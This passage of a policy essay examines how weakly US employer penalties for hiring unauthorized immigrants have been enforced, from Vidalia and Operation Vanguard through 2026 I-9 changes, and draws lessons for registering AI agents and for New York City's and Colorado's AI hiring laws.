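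Several of these numbers could be wrong without changing the result. A company may own many establishments, so the chance per company was somewhat higher than the chance per establishment. But a small restaurant has few forms and would probably pay much less than $75,000. Criminal fines add to the total. The Migration Policy Institute puts civil and criminal fines together at an average of $33.6 million a year from 2005 to 2023, or $48 a year for each of the 700,000. A good part of that average comes from one landscaping company, which paid $95 million in 2017.

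Employers' costs other than fines, *L* in the expected-penalty formula, are probably larger than the fines. ICE had reportedly sent employers more than 5,200 audit notices through 2025, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). If all of them had gone to the same 700,000 establishments in one year, and each audit had cost $10,000 in legal fees and lost staff (an invented figure), the expected cost per establishment would be $74 a year. Adding the fines brings the total to about $120, which is still 6% of the annual saving from paying one worker $1 an hour less.

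GAO's *Immigration Enforcement* (2006) nevertheless cites studies finding that most employers comply and try to hire only authorized workers. A $19 fine is too small to explain this, so they must comply because they respect the law, worry about their reputation, or overestimate the risk. Most deployers of AI agents would probably register for similar reasons if registering were cheap. The expected penalty matters for the firms that gain most from breaking the rule.

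For those firms, the regulator's best tool is probably a higher chance of detection. At the hiring law's odds of 1 in 39,000, a fine would have to exceed $19 million to deter a deployer that saved $500 a year by not registering. If automated tests caught one unregistered agent in 20 each year, a fine of just over $10,000 would be enough. ICE could never have visited one suspect workplace in 20, but a regulator that can send thousands of test transactions might reach that rate for agents that deal with the public.

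### Arrests of workers and of employers

The Migration Policy Institute counts more than three times as many employees as employers among those ICE arrested at workplaces from 2005 to 2023. Phenomenal World reports a wider gap, with employers making up 13% of workplace arrests under Obama and 4% in Trump's first term, or roughly seven and 24 employees per employer. The two counts may differ in how they treat immigration arrests, which ICE makes under civil authority without needing a criminal charge.

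The law accounts for some of the imbalance. Agents can make immigration arrests only of noncitizens, so they can arrest an owner who is a citizen only for a crime. Employers made up a larger share of criminal arrests. In fiscal year 2009, 114 owners, managers and other officials were arrested for crimes, 28% of the people whose jobs were on record. In 2010, after the Obama administration had told agents to concentrate on employers, the number was 196, or 51%. ICE could therefore change whom it arrested, at least on a modest scale.

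Few of these managers faced charges under the hiring law. TRAC, a Syracuse University research center that obtains Justice Department records through litigation, found that the government prosecuted only 11 people, and no companies, under the law between April 2018 and March 2019. Three of the 11 people convicted that year received prison sentences. TRAC's *Few Prosecuted for Illegal Employment of Immigrants* adds that prosecutions had exceeded 20 a year only briefly, in 2005 and in Obama's first year. Tumulty's *Want to fix immigration?* (2024) quotes TRAC figures showing fewer than a dozen prosecutions in fiscal year 2023.

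TRAC's count understates the risk to managers, because prosecutors can charge the same conduct as harboring, document fraud or money laundering. Harboring carries much longer sentences than the six months allowed under the 1986 Act. But the count is good evidence that the government has rarely used the criminal penalty Congress wrote for employers. Over the same 12 months, prosecutors charged 85,727 people with illegal entry, which is far easier to prove because the evidence is usually that a border agent found the person just across the border.

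Arresting workers did not reliably stop them from working. In 2004 the government placed people arrested at workplaces among its lowest priorities for detention. Staff in 8 of the 12 field offices told GAO that a shortage of detention space made their work less effective, because ICE was likely to release the workers and some might return to the same employer. In those years, an employer might therefore lose a few days' labor from a raid that took the government months of work.

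A regulator of AI agents would face a similar temptation, because stopping an agent is easier than fining its deployer. It could block 50,000 agents in a month and announce the total, while the firms behind them started new copies the same day. The agents would lose nothing comparable to what a deported worker loses, so the objection is more to the wasted effort than to any injustice. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to deregister the firm along with its agents, and to publish separate counts of deployers penalized and agents blocked.

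### Raids during labor disputes

Immigration enforcement can also help an employer get rid of union supporters at little cost. In 1976 workers at Sure-Tan, a Chicago leather company, chose a union, and the company's president wrote to the immigration service asking it to check their status. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the letter was an unfair labor practice, but that the workers whom the government had removed could not get their jobs back or receive back pay.

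In a 2004 investigation, labor lawyer Michael Wishnie found that labor agencies had investigated or brought proceedings against 102 of 184 businesses (55%) that the immigration service had raided. This is consistent with suspicions that some employers called in the agents, or that agents followed up workers' complaints by arresting the workers, but it cannot establish either. Firms that underpay their staff are more likely both to hire unauthorized workers and to attract labor inspectors, so many raids would have hit firms with labor disputes even if the disputes did not prompt them. A comparison with similar firms that agents did not raid would have helped test these suspicions.

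An employer may be able to keep workers quiet just by threatening to report them. A 2009 Economic Policy Institute study of 1,004 union elections, cited by Phenomenal World, found that employers threatened to refer workers to ICE in half of those where most workers were undocumented. Workers who fear a raid are unlikely to report their employer for anything, including hiring them illegally.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security began offering temporary protection from deportation to workers involved in labor disputes, and 7,700 had enrolled by October 2024. The program was close to the immunity Manns proposed in 2006, though it was meant to enforce labor law, not the hiring law.

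With AI agents, the more likely abuse is a complaint against a rival or a critic. A consumer group might run an agent that records a retailer's prices to check whether its discounts are real. If the group's registration lapsed for a week, the retailer could report it and ask the regulator to shut the agent off. To prevent this, the regulator could ask whether the complainant has a dispute with the deployer, and give the deployer a short time to renew before cutting off access.

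### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began with raids, and by April 2025 ICE had arrested more than 1,000 workers, subpoenaed the records of about 1,200 businesses and proposed close to $1 million in fines. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the *Washington Post* analyzed ICE's news releases from January to June and found only one workplace operation that had led to charges against an employer.

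Audits increased later in the year, but the 5,200 notices reported through 2025 were not a record. In fiscal year 2018 ICE opened nearly 7,000 workplace investigations and began almost 6,000 I-9 audits, according to The Dallas Express, and the immigration service had carried out over 11,000 investigations in 1989. Greenspoon Marder's *U.S. immigration compliance statistics for 2025 2026* nonetheless describes a shift in focus from workers to employers. The law firm cites an April 2025 agreement that lets ICE use tax records to find employers whose workers' Social Security numbers do not match. These records could greatly improve how ICE chooses whom to inspect, although a mismatch does not prove that the employer knew a worker was unauthorized.

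The largest change in the rules came on March 16, 2026, when ICE revised a fact sheet on its website. Until then, ICE had followed a 1997 memorandum on Form I-9 errors. Employers had at least ten days to correct "technical" errors before ICE could fine them, but ICE could issue fines for "substantive" errors at once. The new fact sheet reclassifies most technical errors as substantive. Doll and Upadhyay (2026) explain in *Reclassification of Substantive Errors by ICE* that an employer that left out the title of a worker's document used to be able to copy it from an attached photocopy. ICE now apparently treats that omission as grounds for a fine.

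Fines run from $288 to $2,861 a form, so 100 faulty forms could cost an employer up to $286,100. Electronic records increase the risk because one software flaw can affect every form. Bloomberg Government's *ICE Raises the Stakes for Employers’ I-9 Compliance Failures* (2026) describes a proposed fine of $24 million against Walmart, whose system did not show that thousands of employees had logged in and signed the forms themselves. That case began under the older rules and concerned record-keeping, so nobody had to prove that any of those employees was unauthorized.

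ICE may not be able to keep the change. Federal agencies must normally give notice and invite public comment before they adopt a rule that alters people's legal obligations, and ICE did neither. It would probably answer that it has only reinterpreted the existing law, but since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. In August the US Chamber of Commerce asked ICE to reconsider, arguing in *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes* (Shen, 2026) that Congress never meant to impose strict liability for clerical mistakes. The Chamber represents employers and so has an interest in the outcome, but the 1996 amendment does give employers a right to correct technical errors, and that right means little if ICE counts few errors as technical.

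The change gives ICE a way around having to prove that employers knew their workers were unauthorized, because it can fine more employers by counting more errors as offenses. But the new fines will fall mostly on careless firms, not on those that hide unauthorized workers behind perfect forms.

Registration of AI agents could follow the same pattern, since a regulator can check registered deployers' entries for missing fields in bulk but has no entry to check for a deployer that never registered. Senator Warner's draft counts each affected user separately, so a trivial omission by a registered provider might carry a larger nominal penalty than a small fraud by an unregistered one. A right to correct minor errors, with "minor" defined in the statute, would avoid the worst of this.

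In July 2026 Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, described a plan to process large volumes of I-9 inspections, possibly with contractors. Morgan Lewis' *US Employers Should Prepare Now for Increased Form I-9 Enforcement* (2026) cautions that the plan was still being developed and ICE had not adopted it. Funding is unlikely to be an obstacle, since FordHarrison's *On Thin ICE* (2026) reports about $70 billion in new congressional funding for immigration enforcement and predicts far more audits.

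Prosecutions of employers show less sign of a rise. *Employers rarely get charged with illegally hiring immigrants* (White, 2026) reports that Michigan had one such case in 2025.

The government lost a West Virginia case that did reach a jury. In January 2026 ICE agents raided Rio Grande, a Mexican restaurant in the town of Nitro, during a 15-day operation in which they arrested 650 immigrants across the state. Prosecutors charged six workers with using false documents to get their jobs, and four pleaded guilty. At least one told the court that he did so because detention had been so hard to bear. The family that owned the restaurant went to trial. *Family owners of a beloved West Virginia Mexican restaurant found not guilty* (Beck 2026) reports that the jury quickly acquitted them in November. Once again, prosecutors probably found it harder to prove what an owner knew than to prove that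 a worker's papers were false.

The pattern of the past 20 years has therefore changed for paperwork violations but hardly at all for knowing employment. Even if ten times as many companies were fined, or 1,800 a year, at the same average amount, the expected annual fine would be only $193 for each of the 700,000 establishments assumed above, or about nine cents an hour for one full-time worker.

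Federal contractors have more to lose. In November 2026 the administration flagged 1,579 of them for possible failures to use E-Verify as their contracts require, and set a deadline of December 16. It found them by comparing government records, without visiting workplaces. The contractors hold more than $53 billion in government business (Betz and Mizell 2026, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*), or about $34 million each on average. A contractor with that much business would lose about 45 times the average fine if it lost a tenth of it.

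## Onion fields, meatpacking plants and pressure not to enforce

In the late 1990s, members of Congress asked for crackdowns on unauthorized workers in Georgia and Nebraska, then objected when the crackdowns hurt local employers. In June 2025 the Trump administration also gave in to employers' complaints, but it reversed course four days later.

### One day in the Vidalia onion fields

By 1998 the growers of Vidalia onions, a sweet variety from southeast Georgia, had publicly admitted that many of their workers were in the country illegally. INS urged them to bring in foreign farmworkers on temporary visas through the H-2A program or find legal workers some other way, and warned that agents would otherwise come during the harvest. According to GAO's *H-2A Agricultural Guestworker Program* (1998), the growers applied for visas in February and withdrew in March. They objected mainly to the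 pay rate that the Department of Labor required, which was 7% to 28% above their own, depending on how many pounds a standard bag held.

A member of Congress then urged INS to act, and on May 13 the agency began a planned ten-day operation. Agents detained 21 people, out of a harvest workforce of 3,500 to 5,000. At the second farm they met the owners, a congressional staff member and a newspaper reporter, and the owner refused to let them question the workers still in the field. That same day, the growers asked INS to stop, and it did. On May 19, after talks that included congressional staff, INS presented a written agreement under which the growers would share their records on labor contractors and hire legal workers in the future.

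Before the raid, Jack Kingston, a Republican congressman from Georgia, saw "no need to apologize" for cracking down on illegal immigration. Afterward, his chief of staff accused INS of "Gestapo tactics" that had eliminated the labor supply (Kammer 2018, *Three Decades of Failed Reform*). According to an opinion column in the Sun Journal, Georgia senator Paul Coverdell worked out a program for the growers with INS.

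Most of the disruption came from fear, which kept legal workers away too. When agents came to one large grower for payroll records, the 300 people in his packing shed fled and stayed away for up to three days, though most were authorized to work. The largest loss any grower reported was $100,000 on a $2.5 million crop, a figure GAO did not verify. The growers did not raise wages to replace the missing workers. Their promise to hire legally changed little, since they could still only check workers' documents.

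Legal workers were available, but growers would have had to pay recruiters to supply them. A Texas recruiter told GAO that his firm and others could supply workers for the whole harvest for $255 to $448 each, including transport and a check of each worker's papers. For 3,500 to 5,000 workers, this comes to between $0.9 million and $2.2 million, or 1.5% to 4% of a crop worth about $60 million. The recruiter was promoting his own business, but other Texas recruiters quoted fees of $87 to $455, compared with the $8 the growers had proposed to pay.

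### Operation Vanguard

In Nebraska, INS had learned that packing plants could recover from a raid. Mark Reed, who ran its central region, described one in a July 1999 hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Immigration and Naturalization Service's Interior Enforcement Strategy* (2000). In 1992, about 200 agents with helicopters and dogs had arrested more than 300 people at one plant. When INS returned in 1999, the plant had at least as many unauthorized workers as before. Nebraska had well over 100 packing plants, so after a raid each could expect years before the next one. Reed said some packers preferred raids for this reason.

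The congressional delegations of Nebraska and Iowa, hearing complaints from constituents about crowded schools and crime, asked INS to do more. Reed responded with Operation Vanguard, which checked a whole industry at once:

1. INS subpoenaed personnel records from meatpacking plants across Nebraska and in a few Iowa counties.

2. It compared them with Social Security and other government records.

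3. Workers whose details did not match got letters giving them a date for an interview.

4. Agents cleared those who could explain the mismatch, such as a maiden name or reversed digits, and arrested those who could not.

5. INS planned to repeat the check every three months, so that workers could not return or move to another plant.

According to The Nation's *INS Declares War on Labor*, agents checked 24,310 workers at 40 plants and flagged 4,762. About 1,000 came to their interviews, and INS deported 34. The other 3,700 or so, about 15% of the workforce, did not appear, and INS assumed they had left their jobs. Some had probably left before the letters arrived, because collecting the records took six to nine months and packing plants lose workers quickly. At least a fifth of the people flagged turned out to be authorized to work.

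The operation was still far more effective than a raid, and it soon drew opposition. Government Executive's *Immigration Overload* (2000) quotes Milo Mumgaard, a lawyer for immigrants, who said that in February 1999 the delegation had complained to INS that it would not be tough enough on the workers it found. By May the same politicians were criticizing the operation for its effect on the industry. The packers' early warnings had not swayed them, but they changed sides once cattle growers saw that slower slaughter lines would hurt growers too. Ben Nelson, a Democrat who had just left office as governor, said the program "kicks agriculture right in the shins". His Republican successor, Mike Johanns, appointed a task force that called for an amnesty for the state's unauthorized workers.

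Kammer reports that the head of INS, Doris Meissner, eventually told Reed to "rethink" Vanguard, and that he took this to mean the operation was over. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's crackdown focuses on people in the U.S. illegally* (2017) also attributes the end to political pressure. Both accounts rely heavily on Reed, who had designed the operation and had reason to blame politicians for its end. Government Executive reported at the time that the Social Security Administration was worried about privacy and had not agreed to let INS use its records in more states. These concerns may explain why INS did not expand Vanguard, but they are a weaker explanation for why it also dropped the repeat checks in Nebraska.

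The workers who left had to look for jobs elsewhere, and some took their families with them. The operation also helped employers by weakening worker organizing. An organizer in Omaha told The Nation that only two of the 22 leaders on a committee he had built inside the city's packing plants remained after Vanguard.

### Four days in June 2025

ICE raided Glenn Valley Foods in Omaha on June 10, 2025. The next day, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins told President Trump that farmers were worried about raids, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trump decides to pause ICE raids in agriculture, meatpacking, and hospitality* (2025). On June 12, Trump wrote that his immigration policy was taking "very good, long time workers" away from farmers and hotels (Mediaite, *Trump Reverses Course on ICE Raids at Restaurants and Farms*). That evening, Tatum King, a senior ICE official, told regional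 leaders in an email to "please hold on all worksite enforcement investigations/operations" at farms, meatpacking plants, restaurants and hotels (WLRN, 2025).

The hold lasted until June 16. Alvarez (2025), reporting for CNN, was told that ICE had instructed its field offices to continue the raids. CBS News' *Trump officials lift short-lived pause on ICE arrests at farms* reported that the raids could continue as long as they were targeted. Fortune (2025) reported that Stephen Miller, the White House official behind much of the immigration policy, had set a target of at least 3,000 arrests a day. ICE was making about 1,200. The Economic Policy Institute cites a Reuters report that the heads of ICE field offices doubted they could reach the target without arrests at the exempted businesses.

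The employers quickly won a pause in enforcement, but it lasted only four days, too short a time to measure its effect on arrests. Taylor and Hesson (2025) reported for Reuters that even during the pause, farm groups doubted the order would protect their workers. The pause did not help the people ICE had arrested at Glenn Valley, or the plant, which had already lost its staff.

The raid also had the weakness that Reed had tried to fix. Competitors could keep running and might even hire workers who had escaped. South Omaha has at least 17 meatpacking plants, according to Investigate Midwest's *Deportations threaten South Omaha neighborhood built by meatpacking and immigrants* (2025), and ICE had raided one of them.

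### Who gains, who pays and who complains

Political scientists call this pattern client politics: a small group gains a lot from a policy while each member of a large group pays a little. The Vidalia area had about 147 registered growers. If they avoided the recruiter's highest estimate of $2.2 million, each saved about $15,000 a year, enough to make calling a congressman worthwhile. Suppose that hiring unauthorized workers cost everyone else four times the growers' total savings, through lower wages and higher public spending. Spread over a million people, that would be about $9 each, too little for most people to call a congressman about.

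Some people lost much more than $9. Farmworkers in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas, where unemployment was very high, might have gotten the onion jobs, but they voted in Texas, so Georgia's politicians had no reason to listen to them. The unauthorized workers, who had the most to lose from a raid, could not vote.

Nebraska fits the theory less neatly. The costs were visible enough that residents demanded a crackdown, and the packing industry could not stop it alone. Cattle growers, a broader group than a few packing companies, made the difference. Timing probably mattered too, because ranchers who had no buyer for their cattle needed help immediately, while residents had been complaining about schools for years.

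The INS had reason to listen to both sides because Congress controlled its budget. Its Omaha office grew from 29 employees in 1990 to 107 by 1999, and most of the new money was for law enforcement that local politicians had demanded. Congress could also repeal the employer penalties, and Phenomenal World cites a 1989 field report that found general agreement on the need for caution because "arbitrary, high-profile enforcement" might lead it to do so. This gave officials who supported the law a reason to enforce it gently.

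Phenomenal World calls the result "selective nonenforcement". In its account, employers rely on the government to overlook illegal hiring, while the threat of deportation keeps workers from organizing or complaining. The organizer's experience in Omaha supports the point about workers, since even a crackdown that employers disliked weakened the union effort. But the account suggests a more settled policy than the three episodes show. *The Political Economies of Immigration Law* (Cuéllar, 2012) argues that the system results less from deliberate economic choices than from a law that agencies could not carry out, responsibility divided among those agencies, and a public that reacted to each failure by demanding more enforcement. The officials who reversed themselves within days in 2025 also seem to have been responding to the latest complaint more than following a plan.

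Border enforcement was politically easier because it satisfied voters without taking workers from employers who could complain. Kammer notes that the Border Patrol grew from 3,200 agents in 1986 to 17,499 by the end of George W. Bush's presidency, while workplace enforcement almost disappeared.

### Allies with opposite aims

A better check might have made raids less necessary, but several groups opposed one for different reasons. Business groups feared paperwork and a shortage of workers. Free-market conservatives objected on principle. Moore (1985), in *Halting Illegal Immigration*, written for the Heritage Foundation, predicted that the penalties would turn employers into policemen, act as a tax on hiring and encourage discrimination. Immigrant advocates also feared discrimination, a concern GAO's survey later supported. Bacon and Hing, in *The Rise and Fall of Employer Sanctions*, call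 for repealing the penalties because audits led to thousands of workers losing their jobs. Civil libertarians feared a national identity system, and in the 1990s Cecilia Muñoz of the National Council of La Raza, a Latino civil rights group, called one proposal for electronic checks "worse than Big Brotherism".

These groups rarely agreed on anything else. During Vanguard, a vice president of the packing company IBP asked Father Damian Zuerlein, an Omaha priest who had helped packing workers organize, to join a lobbying trip to Washington. Zuerlein recalled being bewildered by the invitation.

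Congress also contributed to the problem. Howard Berman, a California Democrat, pointed out at the 1999 hearing that the House had repeatedly rejected a meaningful way to verify workers, and had even rejected a proposal to study whether a more secure system was feasible. Employers could also refuse to join the electronic pilot programs that preceded E-Verify. INS had expected 16,000 to join by the end of fiscal year 1999, but only 2,500 had joined by November 1998. Officials told GAO that some employers feared losing rejected workers to competitors who had stayed out. That fear was reasonable, and checking the whole industry at once would have removed it.

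A strong check on AI agents could face a similar coalition of opponents. Hobbyists would object to registering with the government, privacy groups to a record of what people's agents do, vendors to the cost, and shops to losing sales. All of them might accept a law that required a registration number but gave nobody a way to verify it. Legislators could then say they had acted, but the check would have the same weakness as Form I-9. Designs that answer the privacy objection, such as pseudonymous identifiers, are therefore useful politically as well as in principle, because they could separate the privacy groups from the firms that just don't want to be checked.

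### Other explanations for weak enforcement

Employer fines collapsed by 2004 largely because investigators moved to national security work after September 2001. But the events in Georgia and Nebraska came before that move, and INS had already announced in March 1999 that it would put less emphasis on workplaces. A spokesman said workplace enforcement was "not productive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *INS to Cut Workplace Raids, Target Employers*.

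The difficulty of proof is a stronger alternative explanation. GAO told the 1999 hearing that 83% of the workplace investigations it reviewed had led to no penalty for the employer, which might have led INS to give up such work without any pressure from Congress. However, neither the Vidalia raid nor Vanguard required INS to prove what an employer knew. Vanguard needed only a mismatch in the records and a letter, and thousands of workers left. Pressure is therefore a better explanation for why INS gave up a method that worked than for why ordinary fines were rare. The two explanations also overlap, because the business lobby had helped write the rules that made employers' knowledge so hard to prove.

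INS also faced pressure to arrest more people. At the hearing Lamar Smith, the subcommittee's chairman, complained that workplace arrests would fall from about 13,000 in 1998 to 3,000 in 1999, and that Vanguard had led to only 34. Robert Bach, a senior INS official, replied that arrests were a poor measure because people who lost access to jobs might leave without being arrested. Smith called this "the world upside down". Vanguard had few defenders in Congress because employers' allies thought it removed too many workers, while supporters of enforcement thought it led to too few arrests. In 2025, by contrast, the White House's arrest target outweighed the employers' complaints.

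### When customers depend on the agent

A regulator might find deregistration harder to use than a fine because it would hurt an AI company so much more. Suppose Larch Travel's agent handles 50,000 bookings and, in the week before Christmas, the regulator discovers that Larch has been hiding complaints. If the regulator deregisters Larch at once, the agent can no longer rebook passengers whose flights are cancelled. The stranded passengers would call their representatives, and unlike the onion pickers, they could vote. A regulator that expected those calls might do nothing.

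The regulator could avoid the problem by barring Larch from taking new customers, fining it, and giving existing customers a deadline to move. It should apply the same rule to Larch's competitors at the same time, as Vanguard did with the packers, so Larch could not complain that its rivals were getting away with the same thing.

The politics should be easier than with employer penalties in two respects. Registering an agent would probably cost a firm much less than replacing its workforce, so most firms would have less reason to fight the rule. The exceptions are firms that rely on an agent no certifier would approve. Some victims are also well organized. Amazon has spent heavily to keep out agents that pass as people, whereas no company of its size was lobbying for workplace raids. Its support could also cause problems, because it would want to keep rivals' agents out too.

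Funding the regulator from registration fees would make it less dependent on yearly decisions in Congress. But if a few large vendors paid most of the fees, the regulator might hesitate to deregister one of them. A bond that pays victims directly would still work, since a customer could claim on it even if the regulator was unwilling to act.

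## New York's and Colorado's rules for firms that use AI

New York City and Colorado have passed laws that put duties on firms that use AI. The laws cover software that helps make decisions such as which job applicants get an interview, and neither requires anyone to register an AI agent. They are still the closest American examples of rules for AI deployers. Neither has yet been much of a threat to firms, because New York has barely enforced its law and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect.

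### What New York requires of employers

New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to "automated employment decision tools". The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out what an employer must do if it uses such a tool to assess applicants:

1. Make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.

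2. Publish a summary of the latest audit, with the date when the employer started using the tool.

3. Tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose Cholla Hotels, the invented chain, is hiring for a hotel in Manhattan, and its software passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives women an impact ratio of 0.70. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require Cholla to act on the result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The vendor has no duty to audit the software, even if hundreds of employers have bought it.

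New York City does not approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect.

Employers with the worst tools have the most reason not to publish their results, because a ratio of 0.70 would help a rejected applicant's lawyer. The fines, which are supposed to outweigh this incentive, start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations, and each day can count separately. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost almost $550,000, far more than the 1986 hiring law's $2,000 per worker.

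### An employer's judgment about its own tool

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to three situations, in which the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion.

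Suppose Cholla's manager combines the software's score with a reading of the résumé and a phone interview. If the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, Cholla must publish an audit. If all three count equally, the law imposes no duty on Cholla, though most applicants would get the same result. The weights may exist only in Cholla's files or in the manager's head. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law applies to them. That is slightly too strong, because the city can dispute an employer's judgment, but the city would first have to find out how the employer makes its decisions.

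A law on AI agents could have the same gap if it covered only agents that act without human approval. Larch Travel could pay a clerk to click "approve" on 500 bookings in an eight-hour day, about one a minute, and argue that the clerk made the decisions. A safer law would cover any software that places orders or changes records, whether or not a person approves each step.

Soon after enforcement began, student investigators at Cornell University checked 391 employers for published audits and found that 18 had posted one, according to *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024). Outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, since some may have used no such software and others may have decided that theirs did not count. *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, by Kelley and Rogers, cites the study as concluding that most employers had opted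 out of complying, but the count alone cannot establish that. It does show that the law had led to very little of the public information it was meant to produce.

### Two complaints in two years

The city agency waits for complaints. It received two in the law's first two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff. In 2024 alone, it received 436 complaints about sick leave, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025).

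A worker knows when an employer refuses to pay for a sick day, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program scored the application. The city also asks people who complain for the tool's name and type. An applicant would normally learn these from the notice that the employer should have sent, so the best-informed applicants are those who applied to employers that obeyed the law.

Kelley and Rogers instead attribute the silence to there being little evidence of employers using AI in hiring. This may explain some of the silence in 2023, but it is hard to believe for the whole period, since Workday's software alone has processed about 1.1 billion applications, even if it did not score all of them.

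In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

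The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. The review covered only companies that had published something, so it missed those that had published nothing, which were more likely to be hiding a problem. ICE's paperwork audits have a similar bias.

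Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the agency, had told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the agency's approach as "education-first", much as Canadian officials had described their enforcement of employer penalties in the early 1980s.

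Kelley and Rogers write that the agency lacks the power to open investigations on its own. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the auditors found that the law allows this and that the agency rarely did it. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. But it refused to look into why complaints were so few, to search for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Its defense was that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak because the agency was not looking for any.

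### The expected fine

No count of fines under Local Law 144 seems to be public, so the two complaints have to stand in for it. Suppose 5,000 employers in the city use covered tools without an audit (an invented figure). With one complaint a year, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of attracting one. The expected fine then depends on what a complaint leads to:

| If every complaint led to | Expected fine per employer, per year |
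|---|---|
| The largest fine for a violation lasting all year | About $110 |
| A single $500 fine | 10 cents |

If an audit cost $10,000, also an invented figure, skipping it would be cheaper in both cases. To change that, the city would have to impose the largest fine on about 90 of the 5,000 employers every year. The maximum fine is already high enough, but employers had no real chance of having to pay it.

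According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and its new head, Sam Levine, has brought the aggressive approach he took at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In September 2026 the city won $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

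No similar case under Local Law 144 seems to have followed. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* lists the agency's first priorities as hidden fees and subscription traps, which customers notice on their bills. Levine could still turn to hiring tools, but to find violations he would have to demand records from employers that have posted nothing, which his predecessors declined to do.

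### How Colorado rewrote its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was much broader than New York's law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially contribute to important decisions about jobs, health care, education or housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by the software. Deployers also had to run a risk-management program and write a yearly impact assessment of each system.

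Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 and wrote to legislators the same day about his reservations. A month later, Polis, the attorney general and the Senate majority leader promised businesses in an open letter to revise it. Companies therefore had good reason to delay preparing for it.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators could not agree on changes to the Act in their regular 2025 session, and that in a special session they agreed only to move its start from February to June 2026. It also reports that a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026 and that Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Before the stay, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Department of Justice had joined a suit challenging the Act under the Constitution, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No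 Longer Exists* (2026).

Technology companies had pressed for the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* mentions industry warnings that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) also points to scrutiny from the federal government and Polis. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the replacement had broad support from both parties.

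| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" an important decision |
| Deployer's main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management, yearly impact assessments | Notice to the person, records, an explanation after a bad result, human review on request |
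| If developer and deployer are both at fault | Either may have to pay everything | Each pays according to its share of the fault |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Start | February 2026, then June 2026, then never | January 1, 2027 |

Neither law is in force today. Colorado's replacement law takes effect in less than four weeks unless xAI's challenge delays it, a possibility that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raised in May.

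Accounts differ on whether Colorado retreated from regulating AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new version as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, describes it as a repeal of significant parts of the Act.

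The new law should be easier to enforce than New York's in one respect. A deployer has 30 days to tell a person who gets an unfavorable decision why it happened and what part the software played, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026). A rejected applicant in Denver would then know they had something to complain about, which few applicants in New York do. The applicant would not have learned this from an impact assessment filed at the company.

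ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. But until 2030 a deployer has 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was intentional or repeated. This weakens the penalty, because a firm could ignore the law, wait for the attorney general's letter, comply within 60 days and pay nothing. To fine it for a first violation, the attorney general would have to prove intent, the same kind of requirement that defeated most cases against employers. A grace period makes sense for a missing form or a late notice, but much less for a firm that never tried to comply.

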